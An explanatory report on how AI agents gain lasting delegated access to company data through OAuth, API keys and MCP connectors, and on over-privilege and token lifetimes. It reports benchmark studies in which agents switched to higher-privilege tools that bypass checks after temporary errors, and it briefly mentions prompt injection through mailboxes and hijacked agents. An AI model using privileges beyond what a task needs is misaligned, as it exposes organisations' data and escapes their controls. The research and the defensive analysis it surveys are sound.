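# How AI agents with lasting delegated access expose organisational data

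## How an AI agent gets access to company data

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools. Companies use agents to sort email, search files, update customer records and change code. To do this, an agent needs delegated access, which is permission to use a person's or an organisation's account without having the password. The permission usually takes the form of a token or key, a string of characters that the agent's software sends with every request. An employee can grant it in under a minute, and it may keep working long after the task it was granted for is finished. How much data an agent could expose depends largely on the terms of the permission and on who obtains the token or key.

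*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. It distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act on decisions that the model makes as it runs. South points out that services treat an agent like any other client application, so the access rules developed for web and phone apps apply to it too. An ordinary app acts when its user presses a button, which leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. An agent may instead start from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice and work out the steps from there. The user therefore grants permission before anybody knows exactly which requests the agent will make with it.

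In an invented example, Ruth sells laboratory equipment. Her employer keeps its mail and files with Google and its customer records in a database that another company runs. It also pays an AI vendor for a sales assistant. Before each of Ruth's meetings, the assistant reads her recent correspondence with the customer, finds the latest quotation, checks the customer's record and drafts a follow-up email. To do this, it needs access to her mailbox, the file store and the customer database, none of which the AI vendor runs.

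### Access without the password

Ruth could give the assistant her password, which is how outside applications used to get access. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this method. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could reach everything the password opened for as long as the password worked. The account's owner could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password opened. OAuth, the protocol the document standardises, replaces the password with a separate credential that the owner can limit and withdraw.

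OAuth has four parties. Ruth is the resource owner, the person who can grant access. The sales assistant is the client. The authorisation server, here Google's login service, checks who Ruth is and issues tokens. The resource server, here Gmail's application programming interface (API, the channel through which programs use a service), holds the messages and releases them to software with a valid token. In the authorisation-code flow, the version that matters most for agents, the exchange runs like this:

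1. Ruth clicks a button to connect her mailbox. The assistant sends her browser to Google's authorisation server with a request that carries the assistant's identifier, the permissions it needs, a return address and a value for matching the reply to the request.
2. Ruth logs in on Google's own page, so the assistant never handles her password. Google then shows a consent screen with the permissions on it, and she accepts or refuses.
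3. If she accepts, Google's server sends her browser back to the return address with an authorisation code. The code is only a voucher. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most, and it works once. If someone presents it a second time, the server must refuse and should cancel any tokens it has already issued against it.
4. The assistant's server sends the code directly to Google's authorisation server, along with proof of its own identity, and receives an access token. It may receive a refresh token as well. Neither passes through Ruth's browser.
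5. The assistant makes its first API call. It requests recent messages from the customer and attaches the access token; Gmail's server checks the token and returns the messages.

Google now has a record, called the grant, that this application may use this account. The access token is usually short-lived, and in Hardt's sample response it expires after one hour. The refresh token lets the assistant carry on after that. The assistant sends it to the authorisation server and gets a new access token, with the same permissions or narrower ones, without Ruth having to do anything. Refresh tokens go only to the authorisation server, never to the service that holds the data, and whoever runs that server largely decides how long they last.

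A version of the assistant that ran on Ruth's laptop would have trouble proving its identity in step four, because anyone with a copy of the program can extract the secret it uses to do so. Google tells developers that a secret inside an installed app does not count as a secret. The usual remedy is PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main protection for such programs. The program generates a one-time value, sends only a value derived from it in step one and reveals the original in step four. A thief who intercepts the code in between cannot redeem it without the original value.

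The permissions on the consent screen correspond to scopes, which are short strings that the service defines. The client lists them with spaces between, and each one adds to what the token allows. For Ruth's mail and files the request might contain:

`gmail.readonly gmail.compose drive.readonly`

These scope names omit the web-address prefix that Google puts in front of each one. All three appear in Google's *Restricted Scopes*, which also lists the broader `gmail.modify` and `drive`. Each scope names a type of data and, in most cases, what software may do with it. `gmail.readonly` cannot be limited to messages from one customer, which is one reason permissions end up broader than the job requires. The authorisation server may grant less than the client requested, provided it reports what it granted. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible and to request each one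 only when it is needed, so an app should wait to request calendar access until the user presses the button that adds an event. The advice on timing is hard to apply to an agent, because it may access the calendar without a user pressing a button.

Access tokens of this kind are generally bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt (2012) define in a companion specification as tokens that any party in possession of them can use. In the assistant's call to Gmail, the token sits in a line that begins `Authorization: Bearer`. The server can check that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that its scopes cover the request. But nothing in the token proves that the sender is the sales assistant, so a copied token works as well as the original.

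### Keys, service accounts, administrators and browsers

Many agents get access without a consent screen. Someone with access to the customer database can generate an API key, a fixed secret that identifies a program to a service, and paste it into the assistant's settings. These keys often never expire. Zhou and colleagues associate them with single-user agents or connections set up by hand, because a key offers no standard way for many users to log in and consent. Companies use them more widely than this suggests. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Both figures come from an earlier source, so they are only a rough indication.

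A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Google gives each one its own email address and at least one pair of cryptographic keys. The program signs a request with the private key, and Google's server returns an access token. No consent screen appears, because no user takes part. The employer's own developers would probably use a service account if they wanted the sales assistant to compile a nightly report from a shared store of sales data.

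With administrator consent, Ruth's IT department makes the decision instead of Ruth. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. In June 2026, its maintainers declared stable a form of administrator consent called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. An administrator enables a connection in the company's identity provider, the system behind its single sign-on, and sets which groups and roles may use it. When Ruth logs in to the AI product, the product gets a signed statement of her identity from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token. She never sees a consent screen for the database. Okta was the first identity provider to support the scheme, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built it into its products.

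The maintainers argue that this gives security staff one policy and one audit trail, instead of whatever each employee happened to accept, and that it stops employees from linking personal accounts to work tools by mistake. Both points seem right, but a single decision also connects everyone in the group on their next login, including people who would never have connected the agent themselves.

An agent can also work without the API by using a browser where Ruth has already logged in, reading the page and clicking the buttons. The website recognises the browser by its session cookie, a piece of data that the site set when she logged in. South warns that agents of this type bypass API-based authorisation controls entirely. The agent has no scope that could be narrowed and no separate grant that Ruth could withdraw.

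The routes leave the secret in quite different hands:

| Route | Who approves | The secret | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with user consent | The employee | Access token and refresh token | The company that runs the agent, or the employee's machine if the agent runs there |
| API key | Whoever generates the key | The key itself | The agent's operator, plus anyone else with a copy |
| Service account | A developer or administrator | A private key | The team or vendor that runs the program |
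| Administrator consent through an identity provider | An administrator, once for a whole group | An access token for each user | The AI product |
| Logged-in browser | Nobody, beyond the employee's normal login | A session cookie | The browser, wherever it runs |

### Connectors and the chain of tokens

Without a common standard, the AI vendor would have to write separate code for every mailbox, file store and database that its customers use. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to spare developers that work. The AI product contains an MCP client, which connects to an MCP server. The server offers a list of tools, such as "find customer" or "update record", from which the language model can choose. Some MCP servers run on the user's computer and others remotely as web services. AI products package the link to a service such as a mailbox or customer database as a connector, so Ruth sees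 only a name and a button.

A remote MCP server can use OAuth much as Gmail does. Under the current rules, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client first sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and replies with a pointer to the right authorisation server, ideally with the scopes that the request needs. The client then opens Ruth's browser and goes through the code flow. If a later task needs more access, such as permission to change files as well as read them, the server refuses the request and specifies the missing scope. The client can then ask Ruth to authorise a token with more permissions. This new request should also include the previous scopes so that earlier functions keep working, which means permissions tend to accumulate over the life of a connection. Local servers instead take their credentials from the computer's environment, which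 in practice often means a key in a settings file.

The data is often stored somewhere other than the MCP server. Suppose a small software firm runs the MCP server for Ruth's customer database. The sales assistant holds a token that is valid only for the MCP server. The server uses a second token, from the database company, to fetch the records. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the server from passing on the first token and requires it to reject any token meant for a different service. For this to work, the client has to name the intended server when it requests the token. A token that leaks from one connector should then be useless at another.

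The arrangement also gives a credential for the customer database to a firm that Ruth may know only from its name on a button. Such chains are common. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 remote servers that use OAuth and found that 81 of them connected onward to an outside service. They chose the 119 from 2,428, mostly by what they could test, so the proportion may differ among the rest. In October 2025 South noted that MCP had not yet fully standardised how a server authenticates to the service behind it, and that developers often built their own solution.

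### How the MCP rules changed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 5 November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MCP's origins as a tool for local use. The revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorisation framework that follows OAuth 2.1, a draft successor to the 2012 OAuth standard (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The revision of 18 June 2025 classed MCP servers as OAuth resource servers and required clients to name the server a token is for. The version of 25 November 2025 let clients collect consent for additional scopes step by step.

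The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if a reply identifies the authorisation server that sent it, the client must now check that identity before redeeming a code. The client must also never reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server. The maintainers also began to phase out dynamic client registration, which lets any client register itself with a server automatically, in favour of metadata documents that clients publish about themselves.

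Authorisation is optional in the current specification, although Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth 2.1 as mandatory for web connections since March 2025. A remote server that supports authorisation "should" conform, and the strict requirements apply only once a developer has opted in. The authorisation scheme also does not suit every agent. In a roadmap of 16 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers concede that it assumes a person with a browser is there to give consent, whereas the caller is increasingly a cloud program acting for someone who is absent. They add that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. They plan to work on tokens that only their rightful holder can use and on a standard way for agents to identify themselves. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027.

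### How widely companies use these connections

Anthropic, in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), counted more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's connector directory and reported that millions of people use them every day. On the same date, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month, while Anthropic put them at over 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. These counts somewhat overstate use, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and they are poor evidence of how many agents can read company data. A more telling figure in the maintainers' announcement comes from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software and says agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

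Many MCP servers are not listed in any vendor's directory. Zhou and colleagues searched the public internet and confirmed 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Of these, 2,428 used OAuth, 2,312 used a fixed token or key, and 3,233 had no authentication. The search could not reach servers inside company networks, so the true total is higher. Anthropic is testing a feature that connects Claude to internal servers like these without opening them to the internet.

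Employees can also bring in their own agents. Consumer products such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through accounts that the user connects, which may include a work account. If the connection uses OAuth and no administrator has blocked it, the employee goes through the same steps as Ruth did. This gives the refresh token to a supplier that the employer did not choose and may not know about.

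## Permissions wider than the task

An agent is over-privileged when its token permits operations that its task does not need. An operation is an action on a particular object, so reading two different emails counts as two operations. The agent can do its task if the token permits every operation the task needs, and its over-privilege is the set of all other operations the token permits.

Suppose Ruth's mailbox holds 30,000 messages, and her sales assistant needs to read the 40 that concern the customer she is about to meet. The `gmail.readonly` scope lets it read all 30,000. Access to the other 29,960 does no harm as long as the assistant works properly and nobody else gets hold of the token.

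### Three causes of over-privilege

Sometimes the service offers no permission as narrow as the task. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) gives the example of an Uber feature that looks for flight confirmations in a customer's email so that it can offer a ride on arrival. Uber has to request access to every message because Gmail has no narrower scope that would work. Even a careful developer cannot fix this, but Google could add a narrower scope, as it did for calendars with one that reveals only when someone is free or busy. Such changes come slowly because the service also has to keep existing apps working.

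In other cases, the developer requests a wide permission even though a narrower one exists. Canvas, a system for running school courses, lets students attach Google documents to their assignments. Li and colleagues read its source code and found that Canvas only reads files. But it requests permission to see, edit, create and delete everything in the student's Google Drive, although Google offers a read-only scope.

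*Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar requests among apps for Microsoft 365. The researchers found more than 8,000 apps, of which only 1,069 disclosed both a description and a list of permissions. They grouped these by purpose and found 139 (13%) whose permissions were unusual for their group. Unusual permissions are not always excessive. Some of the 139 apps requested too few to do their job, and others used narrow permissions that developers rarely use. The researchers examined eight of the apps by hand and report that six had permissions that looked excessive or hard to justify, but their notes on the individual apps support this for only four. The worst case was monday.com, a project-management tool that requested permission to change how every user in the organisation signs in. Such a request becomes dangerous once somebody accepts it, as happened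 with the "Allow All" grant at the hosting company Vercel.

An agent can also have too much access because its user does. Microsoft distinguishes application permissions, which can cover a whole organisation with no user signed in, from delegated permissions, which reach only what the signed-in user may access. Delegated permissions are safer, but they are only as narrow as the user's own access. Suppose Ruth once spent a year in the finance department and nobody removed her from the payroll folder afterwards. She has forgotten the folder exists, but her assistant searches every file her account can open, so it may find the folder on its first day and could then include a salary in an answer that her colleagues see.

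Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, ask whether an agent should inherit all of its user's permissions. They want companies to reuse their existing access rules and add tighter limits for agents, because rewriting the rules for every agent would be impractical. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. Reuse saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the old rules carries over unless the new limits happen to correct it.

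### What ordinary apps request

Li and colleagues compared the permissions that 62 apps requested from Google with what the apps appeared to need. They drew the apps mainly from the Google Workspace Marketplace, installed each one and recorded its requests, stopping when the last ten apps revealed no new type of data. Fifty of the 62, or 81%, requested more than they needed. Four of their examples show how wide the gap can be:

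| App | Purpose of the access | What it requested | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WellyBox | Find receipts for expense claims | All emails and email settings | Receipt attachments |
| Zoom | List and create video meetings, show contacts | View, edit and delete events on all calendars; delete contacts permanently | Event titles, times and links; create events; see or add contacts |
| Doodle | Find a time for a meeting | Download any calendar; edit events on all of them | Free and busy times; create events |
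| Notability | Back up notes | See, edit, create and delete all Drive files | The same powers over its own files only |

The right-hand column is a judgement by two of the researchers, who worked out each app's needs from the description of its features, first separately and then together where they disagreed. They checked 11 randomly chosen apps more closely, reading the source code of three and monitoring what the others did on the user's device. The checks matched the descriptions, but the researchers could not see the traffic between an app's own servers and Google. The full set of 62 apps was not a random sample.

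Most of these apps were also not AI agents. They include WhatsApp, Pokémon Go and many classroom tools. The 81% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often agents request more access than they need. It does show that software with much more predictable needs was already getting broad access through OAuth, which agents now rely on.

The researchers also worked out when each of the 62 apps needed data. Seven needed it only at installation, 36 when the user did something and 19 on a schedule. The researchers then widened the search to 218 apps, adding ones for Trello, Slack and GitHub, and found six (fewer than 3%) that needed access at times set by neither the user nor a schedule. These six needed it when somebody else did something. For example, Jenkins, which assembles and tests software, has to fetch code when a colleague submits a change, even if the person who connected it is offline.

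Li and colleagues responded by building OAuthHub, which puts a filter on the user's phone or computer. The filter holds the access to Google, fetches the data and passes on only what the app's developer has declared a need for. In a trial, 18 student programmers wrote such declarations for tasks based on real apps. When the researchers ran these declarations on their own data, the filters held back 96% of 500 emails and 97% of 97 calendar events. This suggests that a receipt finder doesn't need the great majority of a mailbox. However, users have to install the filter, developers have to support it, and it cannot serve an app like Jenkins while the user's device is off.

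### Scopes name an action but not its object

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that narrower scopes cannot solve the problem for agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to check their Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. Under OAuth, Chase can ask only whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the agent may send any amount to anyone. A scope capped at $500 would still let the agent send $499 to a stranger. Nobody can specify the right amount in a scope beforehand, because it depends on a balance that Citi has not yet reported.

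Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a permission include specific values, such as an amount and a recipient. Those values must be known when the user approves them, so a task with several steps turns into a series of approvals. Sharma and colleagues expect users to tire of these and switch on automatic approval, which seems likely.

Their alternative, PAuth, uses the task itself as the permission. For the credit-card payment it works like this:

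1. The user reads the text of the task and signs it digitally. The agent sends the signed text to Citi and Chase.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Conventional software then extracts the one request that Chase should expect: a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance exceeds $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records the figure and where it came from.
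4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, does the sum itself and makes the payment.
5. If the agent asks for $301, or names a different recipient, the request does not match. Chase then asks the user about that specific transfer.

The agent needs no general permission to make transfers and keeps none afterwards. A hijacked agent could not redirect the money, because the bank does not rely on the agent to report what the user wanted.

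Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 requests that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. It let all 100 tasks through without further approval, but only after the researchers reworded the incomplete ones to spell out every detail. With the original wording, 71 went through. One of the other 29 asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" without saying which they were. The figure of 71 is probably the better guide to how PAuth would handle instructions as people normally write them, though it may still be too high, since the researchers call the benchmark favourable.

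To support PAuth, each service also needs a language model and changes to its server, unless a company runs a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens. Each service sees the full text of the task, so Chase would learn about anything else the user had put in the same instruction. PAuth treats a language model's output as unpredictable, so a request containing that output never matches the expected one. Ruth's assistant composes its emails, so if it sent them itself, she would probably have to approve every one.

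### When the least privilege is undefined

The standard remedy for over-privilege is least privilege, which means giving a program the smallest set of permissions that lets it do its job. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that there may be several such sets, none of which contains another, although the principle assumes there is only one.

Xu's example is a program that needs to read basic information about projects in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two scopes is enough. The `bigquery` scope permits 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. Google's read-only option, `cloud-platform.read-only`, permits 565 operations across 27 services. Each scope permits operations that the other does not, and neither contains a smaller permission that would be enough. Both are therefore minimal, and the definition of over-privilege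 does not determine which is smaller. A company might prefer the first if it fears leaks, or the second if it fears damage to its data.

Xu measured how often this happens by analysing the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that authorise each operation. For Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365 data, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no unique minimum set of permissions, depending on the type of access. For Google the figure was 3.2%, which Xu attributes to Google's finer-grained scopes. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so the percentages describe what the tables contain rather than the work agents do in practice.

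Microsoft rates almost every permission from 1 to 4 for privilege, but permissions that allow the same task often get the same rating. For example, Microsoft gives a 4 both to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests) and to one that reaches 11, though either lets a program list and create records of OAuth grants.

Xu also asked six leading models to choose the permission that granted the least additional authority. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 choices. Yet in 22.1% of the choices, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, the number that change data, the number of services and whether the permission reached administrative functions. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, which seems right because the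 choice depends on which kind of loss the organisation minds more.

### Do agents choose stronger tools than they need?

Wide permissions matter less if the agent never uses the ones it doesn't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents avoid using unnecessary privileges. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel form, which checks and logs the change, or bypass the checks by writing directly to the employee database. The agent has five turns, and the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance.

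The researchers counted how often an agent used a stronger tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 more after trying two.

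The count leaves out a good deal. An agent that tries all three ordinary tools once and then moves to a stronger one gets a clean score, although any ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and counted these cases as well:

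| Model | Used a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished the task without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained in the first column but is the worst of the four in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool. It also rarely finished, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure, which is a good way to fail when a company is worried about its data.

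Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from using tools with more privilege than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested one such method on Qwen2.5-7B. Its refusal rate on a separate test of harmful requests rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its over-privileged tool use also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, cutting over-privileged tool use by Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%. Parkinson and colleagues tried a simpler approach, labelling each tool with its privilege level and telling the model to prefer the lowest. This raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B finished without a higher-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even so, five of the eight models completed fewer than a third of the scenarios this way under their best settings.

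Both studies used simulated tools, and neither included the newest models, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. How the agents reacted to failure is the more useful finding, because temporary errors are routine in real systems. An agent cannot switch to a stronger tool that its token does not cover, which is a good reason to limit the token's permissions instead of relying on the model to avoid such tools.

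### What write access adds

Someone who misuses read access can learn what an organisation knows. Write access adds four more kinds of harm, two of which can also disclose data.

The most obvious harm is altered or deleted records. Longo and colleagues found that Officely, a tool for booking desks, requested permission to delete any chat message in the organisation. Zoom's request in the table above included permission to permanently delete contacts. An honest mistake can also cause such damage, and a wrong figure in a customer database may go unnoticed for months.

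Agents with write access can also send messages, which can carry data out of the organisation with the authority of the sender's name. Services often bundle permission to send with more limited permissions. Ruth's assistant only drafts follow-up emails, but the `gmail.compose` scope it uses also permits sending, so only the assistant's own software prevents it from sending a draft to a customer.

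Changing sharing settings can expose data without any message leaving the company. An agent that can edit a folder's permissions could open it to outsiders, who would then read the files through their own accounts. Officely also requested the power to add people to any chat, and a new member may be able to read what the others thought was private.

Finally, an agent can plant content that people and other agents may read. A false price in a shared document misleads the next salesperson who opens it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a mailbox is both something an agent reads and a source of hostile instructions. The same is true of any shared file or customer record, so an agent that can edit one can influence other agents that read it.

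Developers could often request narrower permissions. Li and colleagues judged that 176 of the 218 apps they studied needed only particular types of action, such as creating events but not deleting them. But demand for write access is growing. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which the share of tools that take actions grew over time.

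### Does an agent need broad permissions in advance?

One can argue that an agent needs wide permissions to be useful. Nobody can list its operations beforehand, and an agent that stops to ask about each one saves Ruth little time.

An agent does not need every permission from the start, even though nobody can list every step in advance. It can acquire permissions as the work proceeds, and the current MCP rules already let a server request a missing scope partway through a task. Xu simulated this step-by-step approach with 23,448 workflows of two to eight operations, each within a single Google service. A program that took the narrowest sufficient permission at each step ended up with the smallest permission for the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. But the simulation did not count how often a user would have to approve something, and real tasks often cross several services.

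In PAuth, 71 of the 100 tasks ran with the original wording without interrupting the user for further approval, even though the agent had no broad permission. Some of these tasks involved several steps and values unknown at the outset. Broad requests also put users off. When Li and colleagues surveyed about 100 people, 42.5% said they would be unlikely to grant Zoom's usual request for calendar access, compared with 12.0% for a version limited to meeting details. People often accept in practice what they say they would refuse, but the difference between the two versions is large.

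Steering agents towards lower-privilege tools can reduce how many tasks they complete. When Parkinson and colleagues combined the privilege labels with the instruction to prefer the lowest privilege, the completion rates of Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B each fell by about five percentage points. A company may well accept that drop in exchange for far fewer uses of administrator tools.

The objection is stronger when the agent has to search. To find the 40 messages that concern a customer, the assistant may have to look through all 30,000, because a filter on the customer's address would miss a message in which a colleague might have used a nickname for the firm. The task then requires broad read access, but not permission to delete or send anything.

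This argument also applies when the user is away. Fewer than 3% of apps need access at times set by the app itself, but that finding comes from ordinary software. An agent that starts work when an email arrives is more like Jenkins, because another person's action triggers it and its user may be asleep. Nobody can then approve an extra permission, so the simplest course for the company is to approve everything in advance and leave the access in place.

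## Access that lasts after the task ends

Access that a company approves in advance does not automatically end when the task does. Ruth's sales assistant has finished its task once her customer meeting is over, but OAuth does not tie the assistant's permission to the meeting.

People often confuse four durations. An access token often lasts about an hour, while a refresh token may last for months or indefinitely. The grant can last longer than any particular token. The business reason for access lasts as long as Ruth needs the assistant's help, and the authorisation server has no record of it.

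The 2012 OAuth standard sets no limit on how long refresh tokens last. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes that servers tell applications when the refresh token and the grant will each end. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. In its example, a user approves access for ten days, and the server rejects any refresh token that an application has held for more than seven days without exchanging it. On day 2 the application exchanges its token and gets another seven days. On day 7 it exchanges the new token but gets only three days, because the grant ends on day 10. An application that waits until day 8 to make its first exchange loses access with two days of the grant left.

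### One employee's timeline

Suppose Ruth connects the assistant to her mail and, through a separate connection, to her calendar, so that it can help her prepare for a trade fair. She uses it for a week and forgets about it, but it goes on checking both accounts every night. She later changes her password and then leaves the company. Under Google's rules, the four durations would run like this:

| Day | Event | Access tokens | Refresh tokens | Grants | Business reason |
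|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth connects her mail and calendar | Both work, for about an hour | Both work | Both in place | Preparing for the fair |
| 7 | The fair ends | The assistant gets new ones every night | Both work | Both in place | None |
| 60 | Ruth changes her password | Mail token stops; calendar token works | Mail token stops; calendar token works | Mail needs Ruth's approval again; calendar in place | None |
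| 120 | Ruth leaves and IT suspends her account | The assistant cannot get new ones | Google refuses the calendar token | Calendar still on record | None |
| 130 | IT restores the account to recover a file | The assistant can get new ones for the calendar | Calendar token works again | Calendar in place | None |

The calendar access continues for 113 days after the business reason for it ends, until the suspension interrupts it. It resumes on day 130 because suspending a Google user leaves OAuth grants in place and restoring the account reactivates them, according to Nudge Security's *OAuth grants* (2023). Nudge sells software for finding and removing such grants.

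Google also cancels refresh tokens after six months without use, according to *Refresh token behavior across fourteen providers* (2026), a comparison by WorkOS, which sells software for managing these connections. That limit would not have helped, because the assistant's nightly check counts as use even though Ruth no longer looks at the results.

### What ends access at four providers

The table below draws mainly on the providers' documentation, including Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App* and Slack's *Using token rotation*. For Google, the time limit on unused access comes from WorkOS, and the finding that grants survive a suspension comes from Nudge.

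| What happens | Google | Microsoft | Salesforce | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Access token: usually an hour. Refresh token: usually no fixed term | Access token: an hour by default. Refresh token: 90 days, with a new one at each use | Access token: depends on the session timeout. Refresh token: no end date by default | Access token: never, or after 12 hours if the developer turns on rotation |
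| Disuse | Ends access after six months | Ends access after 90 days | No effect unless an administrator sets a limit | No limit in the token guide |
| Password change | Ends access that includes a mail scope; calendar-only access continues | Access continues for an agent on a vendor's server if the user makes the change | No rule in the connected-app guide | No rule in the token guide |
| Account suspension | Blocks new tokens; grants revive if the account does | Blocks new tokens; the current access token may run until it expires | No rule in the connected-app guide | Ends the member's own tokens; bot tokens continue |
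| Removal of the app | Ends access until the user approves it again | No rule in the refresh-token guide, but an administrator can revoke all of a user's refresh tokens | Ends access when the user or an administrator revokes the token | Ends every token from that installation |

Access may end even when a rule is missing. The Salesforce guide also describes an older release, so a company that relies on Salesforce should use a dummy account to test whether access continues.

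Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days, but each use brings a new one, so an agent that connects at least once every 90 days can keep its access indefinitely. Microsoft does not cancel the old token when it issues the new one, and leaves the developer to delete it. Apps that run entirely inside a browser page are the exception. Their refresh tokens last 24 hours, and any replacement keeps the original deadline.

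Google sets shorter limits in special cases. It says that an app still in testing with outside users generally gets refresh tokens that last seven days. Some Google products also let the user choose a time limit on the consent screen. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* gives the example of a service that transfers a person's data once, where a lasting connection would serve no purpose.

Stricter settings may not affect existing tokens. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, an app's developer can choose whether its user tokens expire. WorkOS found that tokens issued while expiry was off never expire, even after the developer turns it back on. The developer has to delete them separately.

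### Does access survive a password change?

Since 5 October 2016, changing a business user's Google password has cancelled the OAuth tokens of apps with access to the user's mailbox, although companies often hear that OAuth tokens survive a password change. Chun and Winser (2016) announced this policy in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, and Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that both access tokens and refresh tokens stop working.

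Winser and Chun explain that the rule also covers applications that combine mail with other scopes. The request shown earlier covered both Ruth's mail and her Drive files, so changing her password would end her assistant's access to both. A calendar-only connection would continue, which Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid when changing their password?* describes as known Google behaviour. Splitting access into narrower connections is usually good practice, but it leaves some of them active after a password change.

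Even mail access has exceptions. Scripts built on Google Apps Script keep their access, and an open mail session over IMAP, an older protocol for reading mail, can last until its access token expires. In 2016 Winser and Chun also exempted apps from Google's business marketplace. Google's current help page does not list that exemption, so it may no longer apply.

Under Microsoft's rules, whether a password change revokes an agent's refresh token depends on where the agent runs and who changes the password. An agent on the AI vendor's server is a "confidential client", a program that can securely store a secret to prove its identity. Its refresh token still works after Ruth changes her own password. The token also still works if an administrator resets her password in the Azure portal, but a reset in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre revokes it. Few administrators are likely to know this,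 so it is safer to revoke the user's refresh tokens explicitly, which works for every type of client in Microsoft's list.

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking tool Jira, lists a password change among the events that end a refresh token. Other connections survive a password change, so anyone who changes a password to shut out an agent needs to check which kind of connection the agent uses.

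### What revocation does

RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for revocation, lets an application cancel its own token by sending it to a special address on the authorisation server. At Google, the application can send either an access token or a refresh token, and cancelling an access token also cancels its refresh token. Google recommends that developers cancel tokens when a user unsubscribes or removes the app. The standard depends on the application making the request, so a user who doubts the vendor should instead withdraw access through the account settings.

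Cancelling a token may leave the grant in place. In a Slack app that uses token rotation, the developer can revoke one token while the app stays installed. Slack keeps sending the app notices of new activity, and the app may still get new tokens. Uninstalling the app cancels all its tokens.

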